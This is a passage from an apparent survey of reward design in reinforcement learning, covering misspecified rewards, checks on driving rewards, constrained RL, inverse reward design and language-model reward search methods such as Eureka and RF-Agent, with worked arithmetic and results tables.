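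9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 0.35 − 9 × 1 + 0.3 = 2.65

for the walk to the food, the first nine times it eats, the tenth time, the walk back and a drink. That takes 29 steps, so the agent gets about 0.09 per step, less than a third of what it gets for staying put. Most trips would go worse, since the chance of reaching the food before getting thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%. The agent therefore does best by drinking indefinitely. It never eats, and scores 0 on the task metric.

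P25 could have fixed this by lowering the reward of 0.3 to −1. Every hungry step would then give the same reward, so the agent could increase its return only by eating.

About 83% of participants ranked situations in this way at some point, and Booth and colleagues consider it the main cause of rewards that failed to encode the task. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The study may have encouraged this mistake by asking for one number per situation. A designer writing a formula for distance or speed might be less likely to make it.

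P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect rewards at the water, yet P23's own function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], has this feature. An agent that stays at the water gets 0.5 per step. The lucky trip is worth 0.67 per step when the food is three steps away but only 0.48 when it is nine, so the reward works in some layouts and fails in others.

A few trials can easily miss such a fault. Each new agent got a random layout, and the food and water were in opposite corners in a third of the layouts. A designer who trained four agents would have about a 20% chance of never seeing that arrangement.

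### How many experts overfitted?

Booth and colleagues say that overfitting affected 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in easy layouts. One of the 15, P20, had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

Dividing P20's submission by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is similar to the earlier function. Much of the drop may therefore come from the scale of the rewards, which can disrupt training, rather than their ratios.

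The 68% figure depends heavily on how Booth and colleagues defined overfitting. They ignored each participant's chosen algorithm and hyperparameters and retrained all of their reward functions with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded function beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 points with *any* of the three. Over 5,000 attempts, that margin is only four extra steps without hunger per attempt. By this test, someone who found the best reward for PPO could count as overfitting because another reward worked better with DDQN, which they never intended to use. Trying more functions also gives more chances for a discarded one to win by luck.

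Booth and colleagues also compared the reward functions by their average score across the three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) overfitted. This is probably the better estimate, because it is based on whether a discarded reward function was better overall.

### Which of these are shaping errors?

By Chan and colleagues' definitions, the errors in the user study were all errors of reward shaping. The participants chose only the four numbers, and the right numbers would have expressed the task perfectly. They could not add a term or change how the system measured hunger. The LunarLander study has the same limit, because Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight terms they supplied were sufficient. Neither study can show how often designers forget a goal or measure the wrong thing, which are errors of reward engineering.

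P25's and P20's errors need different remedies. A better algorithm or longer training would only make P25's agent more reliable at staying by the water, so the reward values have to change. P20's reward might work with a different algorithm, or after the designer divides it by 100. A designer who sees only an agent that fails to eat can't tell which error is the cause. The designer can check by calculating the return of a good attempt by hand and comparing it with the return of what the agent does. If the bad behaviour has the higher return, the reward is wrong.

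Trial and error can also get stuck on shaping when the fault is in the engineering. For example, tuning the coefficients of a reward would not add a missing goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six programs that automate the trial-and-error loop and found that extra rounds helped less and less. It suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure.

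### Costs beyond a single agent

Overfitted rewards can make research results misleading. Suppose a team tunes a reward while developing a new algorithm, then removes one component to see whether it matters. If performance falls, the component may be useful, or the reward may suit the complete version better. Booth and colleagues warn that comparisons between algorithms have the same problem. They also suggest optimising rewards and hyperparameters together because the two affect each other, and Dierkes and colleagues later did this.

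Trial and error also corrects only the faults that the designer's evaluation detects. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, nine of 67 policies trained on automatically designed rewards earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two of its researchers watched the robots and judged all nine unnatural. The paper also describes simple hand-written policies that earned a comparable reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A designer who revised the reward using only the benchmark's numbers would have kept these behaviours.

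Watching the final agent also does not show what it did while learning. Muslimani and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that this method suits agents that finish training before anyone uses them, but is less suitable for an agent that learns on the job, because its behavior during learning matters too.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. A research team could then tune the second version for each algorithm and use the first to compare the results. In Hungry Thirsty, the first version is simply [0, 0, 1, 1], but Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the true metric is hard to specify for many other tasks.

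## Can people do the work more systematically?

Before training anything, designers can use arithmetic to find some serious faults in a reward function. They can also replace some of the weights with limits, or score the function against an expert's judgements. These methods reduce trial and error, but designers still have to decide what matters and how to measure it.

### Checking a reward on paper

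In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on driving agents. They studied ten of the publications in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information.

| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for driving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping rewards | Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping rewards, and none of the eight studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
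| Order of preference | Two trips that people and the reward function rank differently | 7 of 9 functions preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes the function accepts in exchange for successful trips | None of 9 demanded safer driving than that of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more reward than good behaviour | No blatant cases, but one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
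| Missing outcomes | Results that matter but have no term, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms for the same result, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes that only help the agent perform better | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits details such as the discount factor or what ends an attempt | 9 of 10 publications |

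A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

The preference check needs little more than addition. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, used this reward at each step:

Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here d is progress in metres, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage from 0 to 1, s is how much of the car is on the sidewalk, and o is how much is in the opposite lane. Δ means the change since the previous step, so over a whole trip only the total change in each quantity matters.

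Suppose the car is halfway through a 1 km trip at 60 km/h when it swerves into the opposite lane and is wrecked. Its return, without discounting, is

500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 ≈ 501

Completing the trip is worth 1,003 and staying parked is worth 0, so the reward function scores the crash far above not driving. Most of the researchers trained their agents with discounting, but that does not reverse the order. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, the crash is still worth about 160.

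Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test this way had the same fault. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash matters less. Excluding it, six of the eight functions for ordinary driving had the fault.

To make crashing worse than parking, CARLA's designers would have to raise the weight on damage from 0.00002 to more than 501, or about 25 million times. Even then the function might accept far too many crashes. The risk check finds the chance of success, p, at which the function is indifferent between staying parked and driving:

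G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. For one reward function, written for turning left at an intersection, the returns are −1 for waiting, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. This function passes the preference check, but p is only 0.835. It therefore favours turning whenever the car succeeds more than about five times per crash, or roughly one crash every 110 metres. Even the most cautious of the nine functions would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk teenagers.

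Designers can use the same equation to set a weight. If the highest acceptable crash rate is one per 100,000 km, the crash penalty in CARLA's reward function must cancel the reward for driving that distance, which is about 100 million.

With penalties this large, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

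They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. This has precedent, since governments already put prices on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes avoiding a one-in-ten-million risk of death worth $1.16. But someone still has to set a price for outcomes such as frightening a passenger.

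The checks for missing and redundant terms help with reward engineering. The checks on preferences and risk mostly help with reward shaping, because changing a weight can often fix the faults they find. Knox and colleagues show that the checks find faults in published work, but they did not test whether designers who use the checks write better rewards.

### Limits in place of weights

*Constrained reinforcement learning* lets a designer state limits directly, such as "at most one crash per 100,000 km", which is easier to understand than a weight of 100 million. The agent maximises its main reward while keeping each of several costs, such as the share of time it spends somewhere forbidden, within a limit.

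Roy, Girgis and colleagues used this approach for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They first showed how hard the task is with ordinary weights. A character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, in every combination.

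| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met every requirement and performed well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer grid might have found weights that worked for all three. But adding a requirement multiplied the number of runs by seven, so a finer grid would soon become impractical.

Their alternative still gives every cost a weight, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, but the program adjusts it during training. The agent learns from

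R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂ − …

where R is the main reward, each C is 1 when the agent does something unwanted and 0 otherwise, and each λ is a multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates every multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured rate − limit)

and sets it to 0 if the result is negative. Suppose the limit on time in lava is 1%, λ is 2 and the step size is 10. If the agent spends 5% of its time in lava, λ rises to 2.4. If the rate then drops to 0.5%, λ falls to 2.35, and the agent can pay slightly more attention to its goal.

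Suppose the owner of the delivery robot from earlier sets a limit of 1.5 collisions a week. While λ is below 2, the robot chooses the fast policy C, which has three collisions, so λ rises. Once λ passes 2, the robot chooses the slow policy A, which has none, so λ falls. The program finds the critical weight without help, but the robot may keep switching between the two policies. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random, like that of the robot that tosses a coin every Monday.

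A multiplier can also grow until learning collapses. This happened when Roy and colleagues set an impossible requirement, never touching the ground. They fixed it by making all the weights, including the one on the main reward, add up to 1.

With five requirements, the agent met them all but never learned to reach the goal. Adding a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of attempts solved this. The agent learned even faster when the multiplier for that requirement could also raise the weight on the main reward, which gives feedback at every step. These agents trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for each run in the weight search, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. The weight search still used about a hundred times as many steps in total.

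In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) tested constraints on walking robots. Designers of these robots often use ten or more reward terms, and tuning them can take months. Kim and colleagues kept three: following the commanded speed and direction, using little torque, and moving smoothly. They turned the rest into 11 constraints, such as limits on joint angles, foot slippage and contact between the body and the ground.

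One algorithm adds a term proportional to log(limit − cost) to the objective for each constraint, instead of using Lagrange multipliers. The term has little effect while the cost is well below the limit and falls steeply as the cost gets close to it.

They trained seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. Apart from an automatic correction for mass, only one of the three weights, the one on torque, had to change between robots. All seven met their constraints. Two of the controllers also ran on real robots, which walked over slippery hills, stairs and loose planks.

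Kim and colleagues compared this with a conventional reward of 12 terms, which they had tuned for a robot called Raibo. They then used both methods, without retuning, to train controllers for Anymal C, a robot that is twice as heavy and has different legs. The controller trained with constraints still followed commands well. The one trained with the conventional reward did badly, partly because a penalty for unusual leg positions that had worked on Raibo was too small to matter on Anymal C.

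On Raibo itself, the policy trained with the conventional reward followed commands more closely, with an average error of 0.359 against 0.498. Kim and colleagues reduced the larger error to 0.367 by changing the formula for the command term and adjusting two weights. The main reward therefore still needed both engineering and shaping.

With constraints, there are 14 numbers to set (three weights and 11 limits), compared with 12 weights in the conventional reward, but the limits are easier to choose. A program can read the limits on joint speed and torque from the robot's description file, and an engineer who wants the feet to rise 10 cm can enter 0.1 metres. Other limits took more judgement. Kim and colleagues set the range of the two-legged robot's hip joints after watching videos of it walking.

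In a small demonstration, researchers corrected three faults in a walking robot: its body touched the ground, its feet slipped and its gait was wrong. Adjusting penalty weights took nine rounds of training, partly because they had to raise the penalty for body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. When they used constraints instead, they needed three rounds, one for each fault. The researchers chose the edits themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show how much time other engineers would save.

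Kim and colleagues had to retune only one weight, the one for energy use. A later paper, *ECO* (2026), makes energy a constraint for walking humanoids. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps penalties in the reward but adapts their weights.

Replacing a penalty with a constraint is reward engineering, because it changes how the terms combine. Choosing the limit afterwards is closer to shaping. A badly chosen measure causes the same problems in a constraint as in a penalty, since an agent can satisfy a limit on the wrong quantity as easily as it can maximise the wrong reward.

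### Scoring a reward against an expert's ranking

An expert who can't write a reward function may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Muslimani and colleagues used this in 2025 to define the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which measures how well a reward function agrees with someone's preferences:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the function scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the person considers equal. Like the rank correlations in the Hungry Thirsty study, the coefficient runs from −1 to 1.

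Muslimani and colleagues give an example in which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A risky drive that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

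Changing the return for a crash changes the score:

| Return for a crash | Value of the risky drive | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |

At −90, the function scores the risky drive and staying parked as equal, which is penalised less than ranking them in the wrong order. At −100 the agreement is perfect, but only on these six pairs. The function would still rank a drive with a 1% chance of a crash, which scores 8.9, above staying parked, and no pair in the set tests that. The result therefore depends heavily on which attempts are compared. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, and generated their attempts with agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 attempts closely matched those from 1,200.

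The coefficient stays the same when the reward changes in ways that don't matter, such as being multiplied by a positive number. Potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided that the attempts in each pair have the same starting conditions and continue indefinitely.

In the user study mentioned earlier, which used Hungry Thirsty, practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas and ranked attempts. Their accuracy rose to 93% when they also saw each function's coefficient, and to 95% with a chart of the two rankings added. They also rated the work less demanding, at 2.0 instead of 3.2 on a seven-point scale. They seemed to decide faster too, but the difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the attempts.

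Muslimani and colleagues took the "expert" ranking from the same task metric they used to decide which reward function was better, which favored the coefficient. A real expert might be inconsistent or mistaken, and the coefficient would then give higher scores to functions that agreed with the mistakes.

The later LunarLander study used a person's own judgements of video clips. Practitioners who saw the coefficient once again did better, but they still made dozens of adjustments. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise to learn a reward function. This method matched or outperformed the standard way of learning rewards from preferences on LunarLander and two simulated robots, and it captured different driving styles more successfully in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*.

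The coefficient is mainly a tool for reward shaping, but it can also reveal a fault in the reward engineering. If the expert prefers one of two attempts that have identical values on every term, the function will score them as equal whatever the weights are, so tuning the weights cannot bring the coefficient to 1. The designer needs another term, and comparing the two attempts may suggest which one.

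### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these methods are meant to improve the reward function before anyone uses the agent. *Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead has the agent allow for the function's flaws.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. She tests it where there is only grass and dirt, so she writes nothing about lava. When the robot later comes across lava, a literal reading of her reward gives it no reason to stay away.

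Inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably chose a function that works well *in the place where she tested it*. More exactly, the probability that she writes a particular function is proportional to

exp(β × V)

where V is how much of what she truly wants the robot achieves in the test environment when it follows that function. The number β expresses how good a designer she is. The robot then works backwards, using Bayes' rule, from the function she wrote to the ones she might have meant.

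There was no lava in the test, so a function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one Alice wrote. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward. Suppose it considers values of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely for a square of lava. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the robot can either take six steps, two of them on lava, or walk around the lava in ten.

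| Value of a lava square | Cross the lava | Walk around |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses, so uncertainty alone does not keep it safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, and it walks around. But it would also walk around something valuable that Alice had not thought of, such as a pot of gold.

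They tested the method in small simulated grids that had no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. The robot avoided lava more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which two sensors agreed during training, but one of them registered lava as the target in the test. The robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

In a harder version, the robot had no sensor for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still worked well when the reward used those numbers directly. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as grass, dirt or target. The classifier's labels are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the robot had to find weights that produced behaviour matching that of Alice's reward and work out how uncertain to be about them. The robot that optimized the reward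 as written also did worse, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

No human designers took part in these experiments, and in the simplest versions a program picked the written reward at random. Real designers may break the method's main assumption, which is that the written reward works well in the environment it was written for. In Hungry Thirsty, participant P25 wrote a reward that kept the agent at the water. A robot that assumed this reward was good for that grid would conclude that P25 wanted it to drink forever. Lowering β would make the robot less confident in that conclusion, but the robot still wouldn't learn that it should eat.

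Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would eventually use their uncertainty to ask the designer questions. They also had to assume that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the central assumption about designers but allows any true reward for which a program can approximate the Bayesian calculation. Theorists still use the idea that the written reward is an imperfect stand-in. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, treats the true reward as unknown to the agent.

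Inverse reward design can make up for errors in both engineering and shaping, but someone has to choose which rewards the robot considers as candidates for the true one, how much to trust the designer and how cautious to be. If nobody can write down the true reward, it is also hard to tell whether the robot has inferred it correctly. Knox and colleagues suggest running their checks on inferred rewards too, since comparing a crash with a parked car requires only the return of each.

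## Can a program find the terms and the weights?

Programs can now write reward functions that train better agents than experts' reward functions do, if someone gives the programs a way to judge the agents. Most of these programs change terms and weights in the same edit. A few handle the two separately, but experiments have not yet shown clearly that this helps.

### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto gave the search its standard form in 2009, using the word *fitness* for the task metric. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* formulates it, the *reward design problem* is to find

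the R that maximises the average of F(A(R))

where R is a candidate reward function, A(R) is the policy that a given learning algorithm produces from R in a given environment, and F is the fitness of that policy. The formula takes an average because two training runs with the same reward can produce different policies.

The best reward can change with the learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found in the Hungry Thirsty environment. Testing each candidate reward also requires at least one full training run.

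Singh, Lewis and Barto searched exhaustively. They built each reward function by assigning a value from a fixed list to every combination of a few features, such as hunger and thirst. They trained an agent on every possible function and kept the function whose agent had the highest fitness. Nine possible values and four combinations give 9⁴ = 6,561 functions. Adding one yes-or-no feature doubles the combinations to eight and raises the number of functions to 43 million.

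### From tuning weights to writing programs

In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved whole reward formulas, but this kind of search needed a great many evaluations. Several later methods made the search manageable by fixing the terms. AutoRL, which Faust, Francis and Mehta applied to rewards in 2019, tunes the parameters of terms that a person has chosen. BiPaRS, by Hu and colleagues, and the joint tuning by Dierkes and colleagues, both described earlier, also keep the designer's terms. All three automate reward shaping and leave reward engineering to the designer.

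Language models made searching over formulas more practical, because they can write plausible code from a description of the task. In Language to Rewards (2023), the model only fills in the numbers for terms that a person wrote in advance. Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write the entire reward function. The Eureka paper compared the two methods, using experts' reward functions where possible to build the fixed terms for Language to Rewards. Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on harder ones, even when both methods had tried the same number of rewards.

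In one task, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The fixed speed term was

−|speed − target|

and the language model set the target to 3.6. A robot that ran faster than this lost reward. No positive weight on the term could have changed that, though a much higher target could have. The resulting reward did no better than training on the task metric directly.

### One round of Eureka

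Eureka gives a language model, originally GPT-4, a description of the task and the simulator's code without its reward function. The model writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each, scores the agents by the task metric, and keeps the reward function that produced the highest-scoring agent. It then tells the model how the value of each term changed during training and asks for 16 improved versions. A search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, so one task can take 400 training runs.

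Ma, Liang and colleagues published the record of one round for the running humanoid. GPT-4 had just replaced a term that stayed at 0 throughout training with one for posture, which made the reward

exp(v) + exp(h)

where v is forward speed and h is the height of the torso. During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the posture term stayed near 3.3. The task score peaked at 3.79. Eureka's instructions say that if a term hardly changes, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or removing it. GPT-4's next version was

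exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(e/5)

where e measures the size of the robot's actions, as a stand-in for energy use. The task score rose to 4.37.

The table compares the two versions on a faster run and a more upright posture, leaving out the new energy term.

| Change in behaviour | Gain in reward, old version | Gain in reward, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Running at 5.5 m/s instead of 5 | 96.3 | 0.286 |
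| Holding the torso at 1.2 m instead of 1 m | 0.60 | 0.022 |

The extra speed was worth 160 times as much as the better posture in the old version, and 13 times as much in the new one. GPT-4's changes therefore made posture count for more relative to speed, as intended. Changing the divisors was reward shaping by Chan and colleagues' definitions, and adding the energy term was reward engineering. Eureka tested both in the same training run, so it is unclear which of them raised the score. Some of the rise may also be luck, since Eureka keeps the best of 16 candidates.

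Eureka's rewards beat the experts' on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The learning algorithm's settings suited the experts' rewards because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the two together. But Eureka selected its rewards by the metric used for the comparison, after far more training runs than most people could supervise.

When Eureka started from an expert's reward function, the result beat both the expert's original and Eureka's unaided attempt on every task where Ma, Liang and colleagues tried this. They suggest that experts generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward, that is, at choosing the formulas and weights.

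### Changing terms and weights separately

A program that changes the terms and weights together may discard a useful term because its weight was bad. This is a good reason to choose terms and weights in separate steps, as several methods do in different ways.

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finishes the terms before searching for weights. A language model writes one term for each of the user's requirements, and a second prompt is used to check each term's code separately. The program then calculates typical values for the terms and picks five sets of weights that put them on a similar scale. After each round of training, the language model selects which weights to raise or lower.

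ERFSL was tested on a single simulated task in which mobile units had to balance service against energy use, among other requirements. The table gives the number of rounds the weight search needed, averaged over five repetitions.

| Starting weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without summaries of training | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for similar scale | 0.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chosen without guidance on scale | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
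| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

With five sets of weights per round, 5.2 rounds is about 26 training runs. A designer who knew which weight was wrong could correct a 500-fold error in three rounds by dividing by ten each time, so ERFSL's search is not obviously fast. It needed far fewer rounds than a version of Eureka that rewrote whole reward functions. That version tended to raise other weights in small random steps instead of lowering the energy weight. But ERFSL also had more specific instructions for adjusting weights, which may explain much of the difference.

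R* (2025) finds the numbers without training an agent for each attempt. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a quarter of its new reward functions come from copying a term out of one stored function into another. A language model also writes small programs that compare pairs of clips of behaviour. R* then adjusts the numbers in each reward function to agree with those comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model:

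probability that clip B is better than clip A = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for the two clips. Suppose a parking reward is −(d + w × p), where d is distance, p is nearness to obstacles and w is a weight. Over clip A, d adds up to 3 and p to 1. Over clip B, d adds up to 4 and p to 0. If the comparison program prefers the safer clip B, a weight of 0.5 gives that preference a probability of only 38%, and a weight of 3 gives it 88%. The fitting would therefore raise w. A new combination of terms can get sensible weights this way before any agent trains on it, but a mistake in the comparison programs goes straight into the weights.

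*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stores every reward function it has tried in a search tree, picks a promising one, and produces eight new versions of it. Two come from a prompt that asks for changes to the terms, and two from a separate prompt that asks only for different numbers. The other four combine the chosen function with high-scoring ones from elsewhere in the tree, draw on the history of its branch, or are deliberately different.

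The language model sometimes mixes the first two kinds of edit. In one example, two robot hands had to pass an object between them. When prompted for new terms, the model changed how the reward measured the balance between the hands, but it also cut the radius that counted as success from 0.1 to 0.05. It made the same cut when prompted for new numbers.

Gao and colleagues also tested which kinds of edit RF-Agent needs, on a four-legged robot (Ant) and a robot hand that turns an object (AllegroHand).

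| Edits allowed | Ant | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|
| New terms, new numbers | 5.13 | 18.76 |
| Combining, branch history | 4.85 | 19.21 |
| New terms, new numbers, combining | 5.77 | 21.90 |
| New terms, new numbers, branch history | 5.94 | 21.26 |
| All five kinds | 6.22 | 22.52 |

Local edits and edits that draw on other reward functions evidently work better together. However, the table always includes or excludes new terms and new numbers as a pair, so it cannot show whether two prompts work better than one. In another test, replacing one kind of edit with a general request for a new reward function lowered performance, which is some evidence that specialised prompts help.

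An independent test was inconclusive. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* added RF-Agent's separate edits to a program based on RDA, the automated system mentioned earlier. On four robot-arm tasks, the modified program's success rate was 5 percentage points higher than RDA's, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 points lower to 19 points higher.

### How much does the language model matter?

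The choice of language model can matter as much as the search method. Gao and colleagues compared three methods on seven tasks, using a scale on which 0 is training on the task metric and 1 is training on an expert's reward. The cabinet-opening task strongly affects the averages. Training on the expert's reward gave a success rate of only 11% on that task, so RF-Agent's 79% scores about 10.7. The last two columns leave that task out and use the published scores for the other six.

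| Method | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini, no cabinet | GPT-4o, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| REvolve | 0.67 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

RF-Agent comes first in every column, but without the cabinet its lead over Eureka shrinks from 0.42 to 0.15 when both use the stronger model. A careful search probably helps most when the model's first attempts are poor.

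*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles. The Explorer proposes new terms, the Guardian rescales the coefficients of a good reward function while keeping its main logic, and the Evolver combines two good functions. Early rounds rely mostly on the Explorer and later ones on the other two, so the program moves from engineering towards shaping. With the language model Qwen3-Max, R2E averaged 2.49 on six tasks, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. Without the cabinet task, the averages are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13. R2E also keeps a pool of its five best reward functions, which Eureka lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the roles.

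### Racing rewards with the same terms and different weights

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) searched for a reward function without a task metric. They wanted an agent that would win races in Gran Turismo 7, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship, which is hard to put into a formula.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions, and the program trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1, which can process images, compared the agents in pairs. One of the researchers then watched the preferred agent and wrote comments for the next round. The program chose the five functions with Muslimani and colleagues' trajectory alignment coefficient, but this probably made little difference, because the coefficient became a useful guide only after about 100 comparisons and a whole search collected 40.

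The team ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. They compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent that Sony trained on a reward designed by experts. A final agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
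| One agent per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the person did much more damage than training fewer agents. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to language models, though, because the prompt for the automatic comments told the model to describe the agent's driving without saying whether it was good or bad, while the researcher was free to criticise.

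The program chose its terms consistently. All 200 reward functions from the first version had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% had one for smooth driving. The team therefore asked whether the poor rewards simply had the wrong weights. They adjusted the weights of the other functions to match the best generated reward function, their reference, on recorded driving. The average correlation with the reference rose to almost 1.

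The team trained agents on adjusted versions of two poor reward functions to test whether the weights were the whole problem. With one, the agent drove about as well as the best agent. With the other, the agent finished higher than before but spent more time in collisions.

Two reward functions can have a correlation near 1 and still treat a rare event very differently. Suppose the reward for progress has a standard deviation of 1 from step to step, and a collision happens on one step in 1,000, independently of progress. A reward function that subtracts 5 for a collision and one that subtracts 1 have a correlation of 0.992. Yet an agent could learn to keep its distance from other cars under the larger penalty and barge past them under the smaller one. The recorded driving also came from a single training run, so it may not have covered the situations the new agents encountered.

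This method needs a good reward function to copy, so a designer who doesn't already have one can't use it to find weights. Copying an expert's function would not necessarily help either. How closely a generated reward resembled GT Sophy's had almost no relationship with how well the agent raced. Ma, Liang and colleagues likewise found that most of Eureka's successful rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively.

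### Six methods on equal terms

Each of these methods did well in its inventors' tests, but those tests used different tasks, language models and budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods under the same conditions. The paper tested six of them on simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Each search trained 40 agents, except CARD's, which trained four.

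| Method | How it finds new rewards | What ranks them in BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best one from the last round | The benchmark's own reward or success measure |
| REvolve | Alters and combines rewards in three separate populations | The same |
| RF-Agent | Makes five kinds of edit within a tree | The same |
| R* | Revises the best one, copies terms and refits numbers | The same |
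| CARD | Revises one reward at a time, after checking it against earlier attempts | Nothing |
| RDA | Revises the best reward and a list of subtasks | A language model that looks at images of the agent |

REvolve was the strongest on three of the four groups of tasks and second to RDA on the fourth, which used humanoid robots. No other method was consistently better than the rest. R*, which puts the most effort into fitting numbers separately, did not have the highest average on any task where the methods differed. However, BIRD ran R* with batches half their original size, and comparing complete methods gives little evidence about any one part of them.

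The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each agent at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation.

With so many tests, one of the four could easily be due to chance. Detailed feedback on each term was not one of the four, though Ma, Liang and colleagues had found that Eureka's average score fell by 28.6% without it. The feedback may have helped GPT-4 more than it helps a newer model, or it may matter more on the tasks they used.

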